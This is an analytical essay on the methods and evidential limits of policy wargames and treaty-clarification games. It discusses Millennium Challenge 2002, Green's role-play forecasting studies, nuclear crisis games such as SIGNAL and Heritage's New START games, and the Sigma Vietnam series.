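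General W. F. Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, replied at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He agreed that Red had sunk the fleet, but said this was partly an artifact of how the exercise was set up. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet was in plain view when it would normally have been over the horizon. The staff had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because those systems had been attacking commercial traffic.

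The reason for the chemical weapons ban was that the command had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have waited for a contaminated landing area to clear or gone somewhere else, but here it could do neither. More broadly, Kernan argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. An experiment has to produce the situations it is meant to study, so it has to limit what participants can do. Kernan regretted having used the words "free play" beforehand, but he denied that anyone had fixed the results in advance.

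Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since stopping in the first week would have wasted most of the exercise. Kernan's account also weakens the popular lesson that a poor country could sink an American fleet in minutes, because it says the fleet was in the wrong place with its defences off. Van Riper's naval expert corrected for another modelling error, which had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Leaving out every hit from those missiles saved only one ship, a cruiser, but this correction didn't move the fleet back over the horizon.

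Van Riper has the better case about the later weeks. A shortage of aircraft explains why control scripted the enemy, but beating a scripted enemy is not evidence that Blue's ideas work. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command's own after-action review acknowledged that it had constrained free play to give Blue the win. Kernan, however, put forward only two of the four main ideas as ready, apparently the ones about how to organise headquarters and work with civilian agencies, which depend less on a free enemy. His colleague, Major General Dean Cash, drew a lesson from the days when Van Riper still commanded Red's forces. He admitted that a new intelligence tool had failed and that the organisers had not expected Blue's staff to miss the signs of Red's first strike.

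### Checking the rulings

The easiest safeguard is to write down each ruling, with the odds, the reasons and the main assumptions, before anyone rolls the dice. Van Riper could make his case largely because he had kept the control team's messages. But keeping these notes takes time. Mouat recommends at least six turns of up to half an hour each. With five roles, six turns produce thirty rulings, and at two minutes each the notes would take up an hour of a three-hour game. Umpires from a ministry may also become more cautious once their opinions are on file.

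A second safeguard is to have two umpires rule separately before they confer. If one puts the satellite pictures at 72 percent and the other at 42, the organisers know at once to worry about that ruling. This takes a second expert, a pause in every turn and a way to break ties. It also works badly if both umpires come from the same office, because they may make the same mistake. A British military handbook that Epstein cites recommends rotating the adjudicators, which takes fewer resources but makes rulings less consistent from one turn to the next.

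The organisers can also replay a turn with the other ruling and see whether the players decide differently. Only this check shows how much a ruling mattered to the rest of the game, but it takes the most effort. Three doubtful rulings with two versions each give eight possible games, so the organisers have to pick the one or two rulings that matter most. The players also remember what happened the first time. A desk version takes much less effort. The organisers keep the dice roll, change the ruling and see whether the result changes, much as Van Riper's naval expert did with the missile hits, but this can't show what the players would have done next.

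### What a treaty game can't look up

Even a careful umpire needs a basis for rulings. But treaty games consist largely of what Mouat calls "unmeasurable" matters, such as politics and influence. RAND's social scientists had already refused to invent numbers for such matters. Before a violation has consequences, somebody has to detect it, establish who is responsible and persuade other governments to respond.

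Engineers could test part of the detection problem by photographing a data centre while it runs different kinds of work. But the odds of detection also depend on how hard the host tries to hide, and the people who know what spy satellites can see aren't allowed to say. The table would also need to show how often the pictures lead to a false alarm about an innocent site.

Attribution is harder. Steady heat could come from the security ministry's classified computers, which the treaty allows, and the company might blame a customer. The amount of proof needed depends on who has to be convinced. There is hardly any data for estimating the political response. Even the obvious precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, has long gone unused, so it offers no cases for calculating odds.

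More money doesn't solve this. Despite its computer models, Millennium Challenge still relied on estimates of what Blue's information campaigns would have achieved because, Kernan explained, some effects take longer to appear than the exercise lasted. Van Riper complained that six neighbouring states began supporting Blue almost overnight, without visible diplomacy to explain the shift, and that Blue rejected every Red offer to negotiate.

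Uncertainty about each step also compounds. Suppose reasonable umpires could put the chance of each of the three steps, given the one before, anywhere between 40 and 70 percent. The chance that a violation has consequences then ranges from 6 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) to 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A company with its licence at stake will probably keep training if it expects 6 percent, but may well stop if it expects 34 percent. If the game is meant to test whether the treaty deters cheating, the umpire's choice of probabilities largely determines the result.

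Designers can reduce the problem by giving more of these decisions to players. If two or three people play other governments, nobody has to roll dice for the political response, and those players can argue about what counts as proof. Mouat cites research in which role-play predicted decisions in conflicts better than experts did, and he would keep expert rulings for technical matters. That leaves detection. Engineers can at least give a low and a high estimate for it, and the organisers can play the game once with each.

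## Structured games compared with seminar discussion

Private briefs, binding moves and written rulings take weeks to prepare. The drafters of the clarification rule could instead invite five people who know the subject, give them all the same two pages about the data centre and spend an afternoon asking what each government would do. A game is worth the extra work only if the drafters learn something from it that a seminar would have missed. The two formats usually differ in eight ways:

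| | Seminar discussion | Structured game |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Everyone reads the same papers | Each player has a private brief |
| Contributions | Opinions, which people can revise | Moves, which players can't take back |
| Aims | Shared: to understand the problem | Opposed: each role wants something different |
| Consequences | None | Each turn starts from the result of the last |
| Time pressure | Only the agenda | Deadlines inside the scenario |
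| Cost | One meeting and a short paper | Design, testing, a control team and often several sessions |
| Expertise | Anything a participant knows | Mostly what the role calls for |
| Record | Notes of a conversation | A log of moves, though spoken deals are easy to miss |

### What changes when people have to act

A game can give each player different information, which affects what they are able to judge. Everyone at the seminar has read that the security ministry keeps classified computers at the site, so the person speaking for the requesting government already knows why the electricity figures look odd, which is hard to ignore. In the game, the requesting government's player has only the host's letter to go on and may find it suspicious even if it is honest.

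Binding moves force people to be specific. If somebody at the seminar says the host "would probably send a partial answer", everyone can agree while imagining different letters. In the game, the foreign ministry has to write the letter, and the security ministry has to approve it or strike out sentences. The two may agree on everything except the power-use figure that the other government asked for.

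Having a side changes how people interpret information, as well as what they want. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green describes an experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues. They told half of the participants that they would act for the complainant in a legal dispute and the other half that they would act for the defendant, then gave everyone the same papers about the case. The two groups gave different estimates of a fair judgement because each had read the papers in its own favour. A seminar without sides avoids this bias, but the governments bound by a treaty will have it.

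Players also have to deal with the results of their own decisions, which Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, count among the method's attractions. If the host's player sends a vague letter on day nine, that player may face a demand for an inspection on day ten. At the seminar, whoever suggested the letter simply moves on to the next agenda item. People with plenty of time can also mention every consideration, whereas deadlines in a game force players to drop some, and the organisers can see which.

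### Role-play against expert opinion

These are only reasons to expect a difference. Green tried to measure one using six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers and a steel company's quarrel over whether to invest in new plants. For each conflict, he supplied a description and a list of possible decisions, including the one the parties actually made.

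Some participants, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely, a method Green calls unaided judgement. Twenty-one game theorists, whom he recruited by email, did the same using their training. The role-players were also mostly students. Each read about one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. They then acted out the conflict in groups, often for up to an hour. In the nurses' dispute, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. If the two sides hadn't agreed after thirty minutes, they had to accept the mediator. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

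Random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. Averaged over the six conflicts, unaided judgement was right 28 percent of the time (207 forecasts), the game theorists 37 percent (99 forecasts), and the role-playing groups 64 percent (158 forecasts).

Two published commentaries suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had written about. He left out one of the original six, in which the board of a drug company made a decision with no opposing party in the room. The game theorists had done better than the role-players on that one, by 84 percent to 76. For the remaining eight conflicts, the percentages of correct forecasts were:

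| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's offer to supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
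| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The water dispute is the case most like a treaty problem. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir on the Euphrates, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called the two countries together while their troops massed on the border. Nine of the ten role-playing groups reached the actual outcome, in which Syria released more water.

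The last column gives the success rate of single groups, so an organiser who ran only one role-play would have had a nearly four in ten chance of being wrong. The most common answer among the role-play groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Few people expect role-players to do better. When Green and his collaborator J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 people who had come to hear about the research to guess the success rates, the median guesses were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-players.

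Asking seminar participants to consider how the other government would see things may not provide the same benefit. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this approach on nine conflicts by asking 27 naval postgraduates and 103 students to think about how each party would view the situation and then predict its decision. The postgraduates were right 31 percent of the time and the students 33 percent, compared with 28 percent expected from guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time.

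This is probably because people can imagine another party's position but not how an argument with that party would unfold. The drug company case complicates this explanation. Its board faced no opposing party, yet the role-players still did far better than unaided judges, by 76 percent to 34 percent. Perhaps taking a role in a group helps even without an opponent, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

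None of these studies included a real policy seminar, such as an afternoon of discussion among experts. The nearest evidence is in Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, which found that neither expertise nor collaboration appeared to make forecasts more accurate. Experts without a formal method were right about a third of the time. Those who used structured analogies, listing similar past conflicts and how they ended, were right 45 percent of the time. A seminar could add that step with little extra effort.

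### How far the forecasting results carry

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and three were employment disputes while only one was between states. Green calculates that role-play would beat the game theorists in all eight by luck only about four times in a thousand, but that doesn't show the eight are typical of treaty disputes. He also took many of the role-play results from Armstrong's earlier experiments, and in 2005 he could find no comparable research by anyone else. A replication by researchers who expected the opposite result would be very valuable.

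The game theorists may not have used much game theory. They spent about forty minutes on each of the original conflicts, and Green found no sign that they had built formal models. This weakens the study as a test of game theory, but not as a comparison with seminars, where experts also give their opinion after reading a short paper.

Green's case for learning about governments from students is essentially that the students' groups matched what managers, unions and ministers had done. He also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups of experienced people, including union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but both named the real outcome when he asked how the dispute would have ended. This is encouraging, though two groups are too few to show that officials and students generally behave alike.

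The list of outcomes is a bigger problem for treaty design. Green's participants had to recognise the right decision rather than think of it, and for most of the conflicts the researchers wrote the list after the conflict had ended. Green answers that experts can often write a useful list in advance, and he calls for tests on conflicts that are still open. He also had five people rate each listed option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Role-play averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the result doesn't depend on strict marking. But the drafters of the clarification rule still have no list, and the response they most need to discover may be one that nobody would have listed.

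### The same question in a game and a survey

Green could check his forecasts against history, but there has been no nuclear war between two armed states to check against. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, therefore compared a game with a survey. They wanted to know whether owning "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a small explosive yield or mainly damage electronics, makes countries more likely to use nuclear weapons. Supporters think tailored weapons help prevent war by making threats more believable, while opponents think leaders would find them easier to use.

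The game was SIGNAL, an online game that Whetzel and colleagues helped to build. In each of its five rounds, the three players place tokens where they might act and pay to lay cards face down. Rivals can see that a card is nuclear, but not which weapon it is or where it will land. The players then take turns using their cards, and fixed rules determine the results. Two of the three countries had nuclear weapons. These were all large in 209 games, while in another 216 the two countries also had tailored ones.

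In the survey, 208 respondents advised the leader of a country through a crisis. First a rival planned a military base nearby, then an unknown attacker struck the country's computers, and then a nuclear threat followed. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked.

Reddie and Goldblum's coefficients imply that 33 percent of survey respondents recommended nuclear use if their country had only large weapons, and 64 percent if it also had tailored ones. In the game, tailored weapons made almost no difference, and players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games either way. The survey and game percentages aren't directly comparable, because every game had two armed players who might fire. Among armed players, 36 percent fired first in games with only large weapons, and 37 percent did in games with both kinds.

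The survey's wording may explain some of the gap. Tailored weapons gave respondents more nuclear options to tick, and ticking one had no consequences. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only the action each respondent ranked first, about 9 percent chose nuclear use without tailored weapons and 15 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In SIGNAL, a player has to use up resources to play the card, and the target may retaliate. Players also did things that survey respondents couldn't, such as proposing agreements not to strike first and breaking alliances.

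The game has its own distortions. Players knew which round was the last and could fire then without fear of a reply. Excluding the last round, players used nuclear weapons in about 61 percent of games without tailored weapons and 66 percent of games with them, a difference that could, too, be due to chance. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds that some players ignored their goals and a few fired nuclear weapons at random. The designers also set no special penalty for nuclear use, so that players would form their own norms. The 73 percent figure is therefore not a sound estimate of what real governments would do.

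Reddie and Goldblum conclude that their evidence gives limited support to the view that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. Nearly all of that support comes from the survey. SIGNAL shows that asking people what they would recommend and making them act can produce different answers on a current policy question, but it can't show which answer is closer to the truth. People who fill in a survey alone may also answer differently from people who discuss the question in a seminar.

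### What a seminar does better

Suppose a lawyer at the seminar asks whether the ten days for an answer begin when the request is sent or when it arrives, which might be at an embassy during a public holiday. An engineer then points out that the owner's meters record electricity for the whole building, so the company can't separate the electricity used by the ministry's computers from that used by its own. Neither problem depends on what any government wants. The group finds them by reading the clause line by line and asking who does what next.

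A game is a poor way to look for faults in a treaty's text. If the players disagree about when a deadline falls, the umpire will probably pick a date so that play can continue, and the gap in the text will go unnoticed. Roles also make it harder for players to share what they know. An engineer playing the foreign minister can't explain how meters work without stepping out of the role. A 2002 workshop on chemical weapons inspections, run as a seminar, exposed many faults.

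It is also easier to recruit policymakers for seminars. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that SIGNAL doesn't offer the contact with professional policymakers that seminar-style games often provide. Goldblum and Reddie think such exploratory sessions can reveal what information policymakers need before they can decide, although they wouldn't generalise about behaviour from a single session.

A seminar also has more room for new ideas, since anyone can propose something the organisers left out. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* offers chess as evidence that strict rules and creativity go together. Chess players can be creative with a fixed set of pieces and moves, but treaty drafters sometimes need to add options that a game's rules don't include.

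How much more a game costs than a seminar depends on who plays. In his 2002 study, Green estimated that describing a conflict properly takes about forty hours of expert time. Ten role-plays with students would add the equivalent of ten more hours, because he valued a student's time at a sixth of an expert's. Most of the cost is then in the writing, and a good seminar also needs a well-written paper. If the players have to be officials, ten one-hour sessions with six players add sixty expert hours, not counting umpires, while a three-hour seminar with the same six people adds eighteen.

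### Rank and agreement

Both formats suffer when people defer to one another. At a seminar, junior participants may keep quiet once an ambassador has spoken, and the note-taker will record a consensus. A game makes dissent easier because a junior lawyer playing the security ministry is supposed to object, and others are unlikely to take the objection personally.

Rank can still affect play within a team. If the ambassador leads a three-person cell for the host government, the cell will probably do what the ambassador thinks best. Players may also behave as their real employers would expect. Letchford and colleagues see SIGNAL's anonymous online play as an advantage because it keeps these expectations and existing relationships out of the game, although players have less personal contact than they would around a table. Each SIGNAL country has only one player, so Reddie and Goldblum leave open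 whether teams would decide differently.

Green's steel company exercise provides a little evidence about the effect of strong leaders. In eight groups, he gave the role of chairman to students who had come forward as "natural leaders". Five of those groups reached the decision made in real life, as did five of the nine groups whose chairmen he assigned at random. Forceful chairmen didn't obviously make the forecasts less accurate, but there were few groups and the students had no careers to protect.

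Organisers can reduce deference to senior participants with little effort. Before anyone speaks at a seminar, participants can write down what they expect each government to do, and the chair can read the answers out without names. In a game, the organisers can give the most senior person a role that nobody else has to obey, such as the treaty secretariat. Neither step helps if all the participants come from the same ministry.

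### Choosing a format

A seminar suits questions about what the text says, what the law allows and what equipment can measure, while a game suits questions about what people will do when their interests conflict and they can't see one another's papers. The drafters should therefore use a seminar to discuss when the ten-day period starts, and a game to find out whether the security ministry would release the power figures.

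Most clauses raise both kinds of question, so it makes sense to use both formats, starting with the seminar. In the example, the drafters would use the first seminar to settle when the ten days begin, and would discover that the company needs a role. If they skipped it, the players might spend half the game arguing about whether public holidays count. Suppose that in the game the host answers on day nine, but the security ministry has removed the power figure, and the requesting government demands an inspection. The drafters then know that the clause can fail, but not how to repair it. They could work out a remedy in a second seminar, perhaps a provision that lets the secretariat check the figure without passing it on. Another game would show whether the security ministry trusts the secretariat enough to agree.

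The players in the game should preferably not have attended the first seminar. Otherwise they will know how everyone else sees the problem, and the private briefs will lose much of their effect.

Another risk of holding a seminar after the game is that participants can talk themselves back into their old opinions. Green illustrates the temptation to dismiss a game's result with the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy. Before the government split up the rest of the state generator in 1999, Contact had its executives play the managers of the competing companies in a series of trading simulations. Their behaviour was so unlike what they believed the market would and should do that they ignored the result. A Contact manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future", and that the company had suffered for ignoring it, though this is only one manager's recollection.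 If participants write down their predictions before a game, they will at least have to explain why their own moves contradicted them.

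## What a game's result can and cannot show

Suppose the drafters have played the clarification game once, and an answer without the power figure led to a demand for an inspection. They might conclude that the rule can fail in this way, that it often will, or that it failed because the security ministry could veto the text, and each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

One credible play is enough to support the claim that something can happen. A play is credible if the players had roughly the information and motives of the people they represented, and if no rule or umpire forced the result. The drafters have to repeat the game to find out how often the rule fails. To find out why it fails, they also need a second set of games in which the only change is that the ministry can comment on the text but not veto it. Goldblum and Reddie similarly write that a single play represents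 at best one possible future and does not show whether that future is likely.

### How many games it takes

Suppose the rule fails in 20 percent of plays. The drafters then have a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of seeing no failures in four games and thinking that the rule is sound.

Even ten games without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the true rate were 26 percent, ten games in a row would still pass without a failure about 5 percent of the time (0.74 multiplied by itself ten times).

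| Games played | Chance of seeing a 20 percent failure at least once | Highest failure rate still plausible if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 20 | 99% | 14% |

It takes 59 clean games to bring the last figure down to 5 percent. All these numbers apply only if each game has new players. If the same six officials play ten times, they learn from one game to the next, so the ten results provide less evidence than ten games with new players would.

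Comparing two versions of a rule usually takes even more games. Suppose the rule fails in 50 percent of games when the ministry has a veto and in 20 percent when it doesn't. The organisers need about forty games of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. If the true rates are 60 and 50 percent, they need nearly 400 of each. Few organisers can find that many players. Whetzel and colleagues had an audience in the thousands for their online game SIGNAL, and people still complained of waiting for two others to log in. According to War on the Rocks, even wargames that their organisers call analytic are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables.

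How often players take an action also depends on the game. Players used nuclear weapons in most SIGNAL games, but in a large game described below, only 9 percent of teams did so in the more dangerous of two scenarios. Designers write scenarios to bring players to the point of decision, and may leave out much that would stop a real government from getting there. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) asks why nuclear use occurs in scenarios when it hasn't occurred in practice since 1945, and suggests that the scenarios leave out how politically difficult it would be to use nuclear weapons.

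### An argument at RAND

RAND staff argued about these limits in 1964, when Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged a series of drafts by internal mail. Levine republished the drafts 27 years later because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

In the exchange published as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991), Levine worried that people who have played through one scenario start to think it probable, because the futures they didn't play seem less real. He also complained of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people", because the scenario departs from real events and the players don't share the characteristics of the leaders they represent. His last concern was that if organisers word a result so that it could be mistaken for a confirmed policy conclusion, some readers will probably make that mistake.

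Schelling answered that a game can produce things no analyst can produce alone. He required at least two groups that decide separately, neither knowing all that the other knows or plans. Only then can they misread a signal, or fail to convey a threat that seemed clear to the people who made it. He compared this to a picture with a hidden face. The artist who put the face there can't judge how hard it is to find, and has to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, drafters who have already noticed a loophole can't judge how hard it is for others to find.

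Jones addressed the charge of ersatz history. He argued that a designer could start from today's newspapers, add tomorrow's equipment, and get a reasonable scenario for three or four years ahead, because quarrels such as the one over Cyprus tend to last. He claimed only that he could "think of worse procedures", such as fighting the last war again.

Schelling's defence works for the claim that something can happen, but not for the other two claims. If one player finds the hidden face, the artist knows it can be found, but has to show the picture to many people to learn how obvious it is. The defence also doesn't refute Levine's point about ersatz people, which researchers can test only by comparing different kinds of player.

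### What officials said about nuclear weapons

The Pentagon and its contractors left a large record of games that included real officials. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the files of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 to study why players held back from nuclear attack. The files are unusually frank because the organisers recorded long discussions afterwards, in which players explained their decisions, and because censors worry more about real weapons data than about what players said.

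Pauly looked for five kinds of reason. Players mentioned fear of retaliation in twelve games, lack of military need in nine, and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They gave ethical reasons in three and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

These counts are evidence about why the players held back, but they can't isolate the effect of each reason as an experiment could. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that reputation was never the only reason in a game. The files therefore don't show whether it would have been enough by itself. Fear of retaliation was the sole reason in five games, and lack of military need in one. Ludvik also considered about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In one 1972 game, for instance, the players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited action and also feared escalation, but Pauly counted only the fear.

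Some of the restraint may not need explaining. One of the 26 games was about a crisis in Poland, apparently Bloomfield's game of 1958. NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops put down the Hungarian revolt in 1956, so it would hardly be surprising if the players also held back. The scarcity of ethical talk doesn't show that morality played no part, because people can hold back for moral reasons without mentioning them. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* suggests that RAND's players did so.

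In Pauly's comparison, officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. This bears directly on Levine's ersatz people, because organisers who use students to estimate how often a government would do something drastic may get too high a figure. The problem matters less when organisers compare two versions of a rule, since students who are too bold under both may still show which version makes people bolder. This only works if officials and students respond to the change in the same way, which the organisers would have to check with at least a few games played by officials.

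### One crisis, 115 teams

The International Crisis War Game shows what repetition and controlled variation can add. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* to study whether the ability to hack into a country's nuclear command system makes nuclear war more likely. They ran the game with 580 people in 115 teams, both online and at sites including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half of the players had at least fifteen years' professional experience, but only 16 percent had nuclear expertise.

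Schneider and colleagues had teams of four to six act as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power. They randomly gave each team one of four starting positions: a cyber weapon that could stop a neighbour from launching nuclear attacks, a weakness in its own system to the same kind of weapon, both, or neither. In the first scenario, the neighbour, which was equally strong, stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The teams discussed each scenario and then wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions.

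No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 percent of the teams with only the cyber weapon did, as did 11 percent of those with both the cyber weapon and the weakness. None of the others did. This surprised the many scholars who expect a weakness to be the main danger on the grounds that a government that fears losing its arsenal may want to fire first. Many players with the weakness said that it made them more careful, but some of their teams responded in another dangerous way, by letting lower commanders or automatic systems launch the nuclear weapons.

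With an average of 29 teams in each position, those percentages amount to about six teams and three, and luck could easily explain the gap. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference between teams with and without the weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, there would be roughly a one in 500 chance that all nine or so nuclear attacks would come from the half of the teams that had it. Even so, finding no nuclear attacks among the other half is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent.

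Schneider and colleagues attribute the bolder behaviour to overconfidence. That is harder to establish than the difference in behaviour, because they varied who had the weapon, not how confident people were. The card describing the weapon gave it "a high probability of success", so teams that relied on the weapon may simply have believed the card. Better evidence comes from the teams without the card, about 30 percent of which still included an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command in their plans in the second scenario.

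The game had no live opponent and no adjudication. This kept umpire bias out and let the researchers compare every team directly, but the teams never faced the results of their plans. By Perla's definition, that makes it barely a wargame. The game is good evidence of what groups choose at two fixed moments in a crisis, but not of what the neighbour would have done next or how the team would have reacted.

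### Three games and a verdict on New START

In 2010 the US Senate was considering New START, a treaty with Russia that limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation in Washington, opposed it and supported missile defence. In *What Nuclear Gaming Tells Us About New START*, Spring and Brookes (2010) argued against the treaty on the basis of three games that Heritage had run between July and November 2009.

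Seven players represented countries resembling the United States, Russia, Israel, Iran and three others in the Middle East. They could arm themselves with nuclear weapons or missile defences and negotiate with one another. The group played one game for each policy given to the American player.

| American policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduce nuclear weapons, take forces off alert and give up missile defences | Nobody followed the example, and a nuclear war broke out |
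| Keep a large nuclear arsenal without missile defences | An arms race with only very limited agreements |
| Combine nuclear weapons with missile defences, and offer defences to others | Large reductions and no war |

Spring and Brookes called these results "clear". They concluded that disarmament without missile defence can lead to nuclear war, that the third policy was best, and that New START would probably fail to protect the United States, verify existing programmes or stop proliferation.

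The games do support the claim that a country can disarm without others following, and that its allies may then look for protection elsewhere. This possibility matters to anyone who assumes that other states will follow a good example.

The results are much weaker evidence of the policies' effects. If the policies made no difference, chance alone would still rank the three games in the order Heritage preferred one time in six. The order of play may also have mattered. If the same people played all three games, they had already been through a war and an arms race before the third, and may have been more willing to compromise.

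The policies also differed in several ways. Between the first game and the third, the American player changed its position on new weapons as well as on missile defence. The second and third games are closer to a fair comparison, though in the third the American player also urged everyone else to adopt a more defensive posture. The value of missile defence depended partly on Heritage's rule for how well it worked. Heritage made the defences imperfect, but how well they would work is one of the main things that supporters and opponents of missile defence disagree about.

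The players can't have tested New START's text, because Heritage finished the games in November 2009 and the two governments signed the treaty the following April. The first game didn't resemble the treaty either. In that game, the American player cut its arsenal alone and gave up missile defences for everyone. New START bound both sides, included inspections and left the United States free to build interceptors, though not to convert old long-range missile launchers to fire them. Spring and Brookes describe no inspections in any of the three games, so their prediction about verification must be based on something other than the games.

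A verdict that matches its sponsor's position isn't necessarily wrong, but the match is a reason to look at who controlled the play. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Games II* (2010) describes the 2009 design as a new version of one that Heritage had used before. Spring's *Nuclear Games* (2008) summarises that earlier series, in which a game manager could forbid any move that was "disruptive to the testing of the hypothesis". The hypothesis was that missile defences don't make nuclear war more likely, and the manager was Spring. A test should allow moves that upset its hypothesis. If the 2009 games kept this rule, their results are worth even less as a test.

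Spring's reading of the earlier results was also uneven. He found no evidence that defences had caused the war in a game where only the American player had them, but he partly credited defences for the peaceful endings of two games where they were more widely shared. Both judgements may be correct, but with so few plays, a critic could just as easily reverse them.

Heritage could have made a stronger case by replaying each policy with new groups in a different order, and by asking a treaty supporter to run half the games. Other researchers would also need the full design and data. The Hoover Institution quotes Schneider as saying that she had to publish both for her own games, and that the Defense Department generally doesn't.

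Games about a war over Taiwan have since led to another pair of opposing conclusions about American nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) argues that a wargaming study found no evidence that a larger or more varied American arsenal would have improved deterrence. Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, published by Heritage, report that limited nuclear war could grow out of a conventional one, and argue for stronger American nuclear forces in the region. The two findings are compatible, because a conventional war could turn nuclear whether or not a larger arsenal would improve deterrence. Neither is enough to settle how many nuclear weapons the United States should have.

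### Games that came true

A game's organisers can also wait and compare its result with what happens. The best-known success is the Sigma series on Vietnam, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the result hardly changed, even though the players, scenarios and rules did. In the games, the American side bombed North Vietnam, the North kept fighting, and the war became long, costly and unpopular. After the first game, in 1962, the organisers warned that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time".

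Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes the April 1964 game from the point of view of a CIA officer who worked on Vietnam at the time. The players were mostly officers between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, along with intelligence staff, and some of the American team firmly believed in air power. By the end, the North had taken heavy punishment but was still increasing its pressure on the South. The Americans could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game.

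LeMay had a point about the method, though the war went much as the game had. According to the archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, the game used free adjudication, so the umpires decided what the bombing achieved. The game's director thought the North could probably absorb any punishment the South could deliver. If the umpires started with that belief, replaying the game under the same agency would repeat both the belief and the result, so several games would be little better evidence about bombing than one.

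The forecast is more convincing because other people reached it without playing a game. In early 1964, a small group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks studying a plan to bomb North Vietnam. They concluded that the North cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about saving its factories, and that it would answer escalation with escalation. The government therefore didn't need a game to foresee the problem, but the game did expose what American planners were taking for granted. Two CIA officers who had played wrote to their director that colleagues had blithely assumed bombing would make the North call off the guerrillas, and had seriously underestimated public opinion at home and abroad.

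As with the Naval War College's games against Japan, one famous success says little about how often games get the future right.

The 2019 exercise Crimson Contagion has a similar reputation. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran it from January to August with other federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals and companies. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza strain from China, and planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Officials couldn't agree on which agency was in charge, states didn't know how to request equipment, and the country couldn't make enough masks and other protective supplies. All three problems recurred after Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020.

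The organisers chose a pandemic as the scenario, so the arrival of a real one does not count as a successful prediction. The exercise's findings were the problems officials encountered when they had to work together. One run was enough to support the claim that such problems can occur, particularly since many participants were playing their own jobs. The exercise was less useful for understanding the disease, because planners knew how to make influenza vaccines and already had antiviral drugs, whereas Covid-19 began with neither a vaccine nor an effective treatment.

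### Whether anyone acted

Schneider and Ganz report that the Sigma games led John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, to lose confidence in bombing. Ball asked his superior why the government was considering air strikes when a game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". He was right about the war, but this was the kind of overstatement that Levine had feared, and it gave his opponents something to attack. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, objected that the games gave too much weight to human emotion and too little to calculations of damage. McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor, also dismissed the games.

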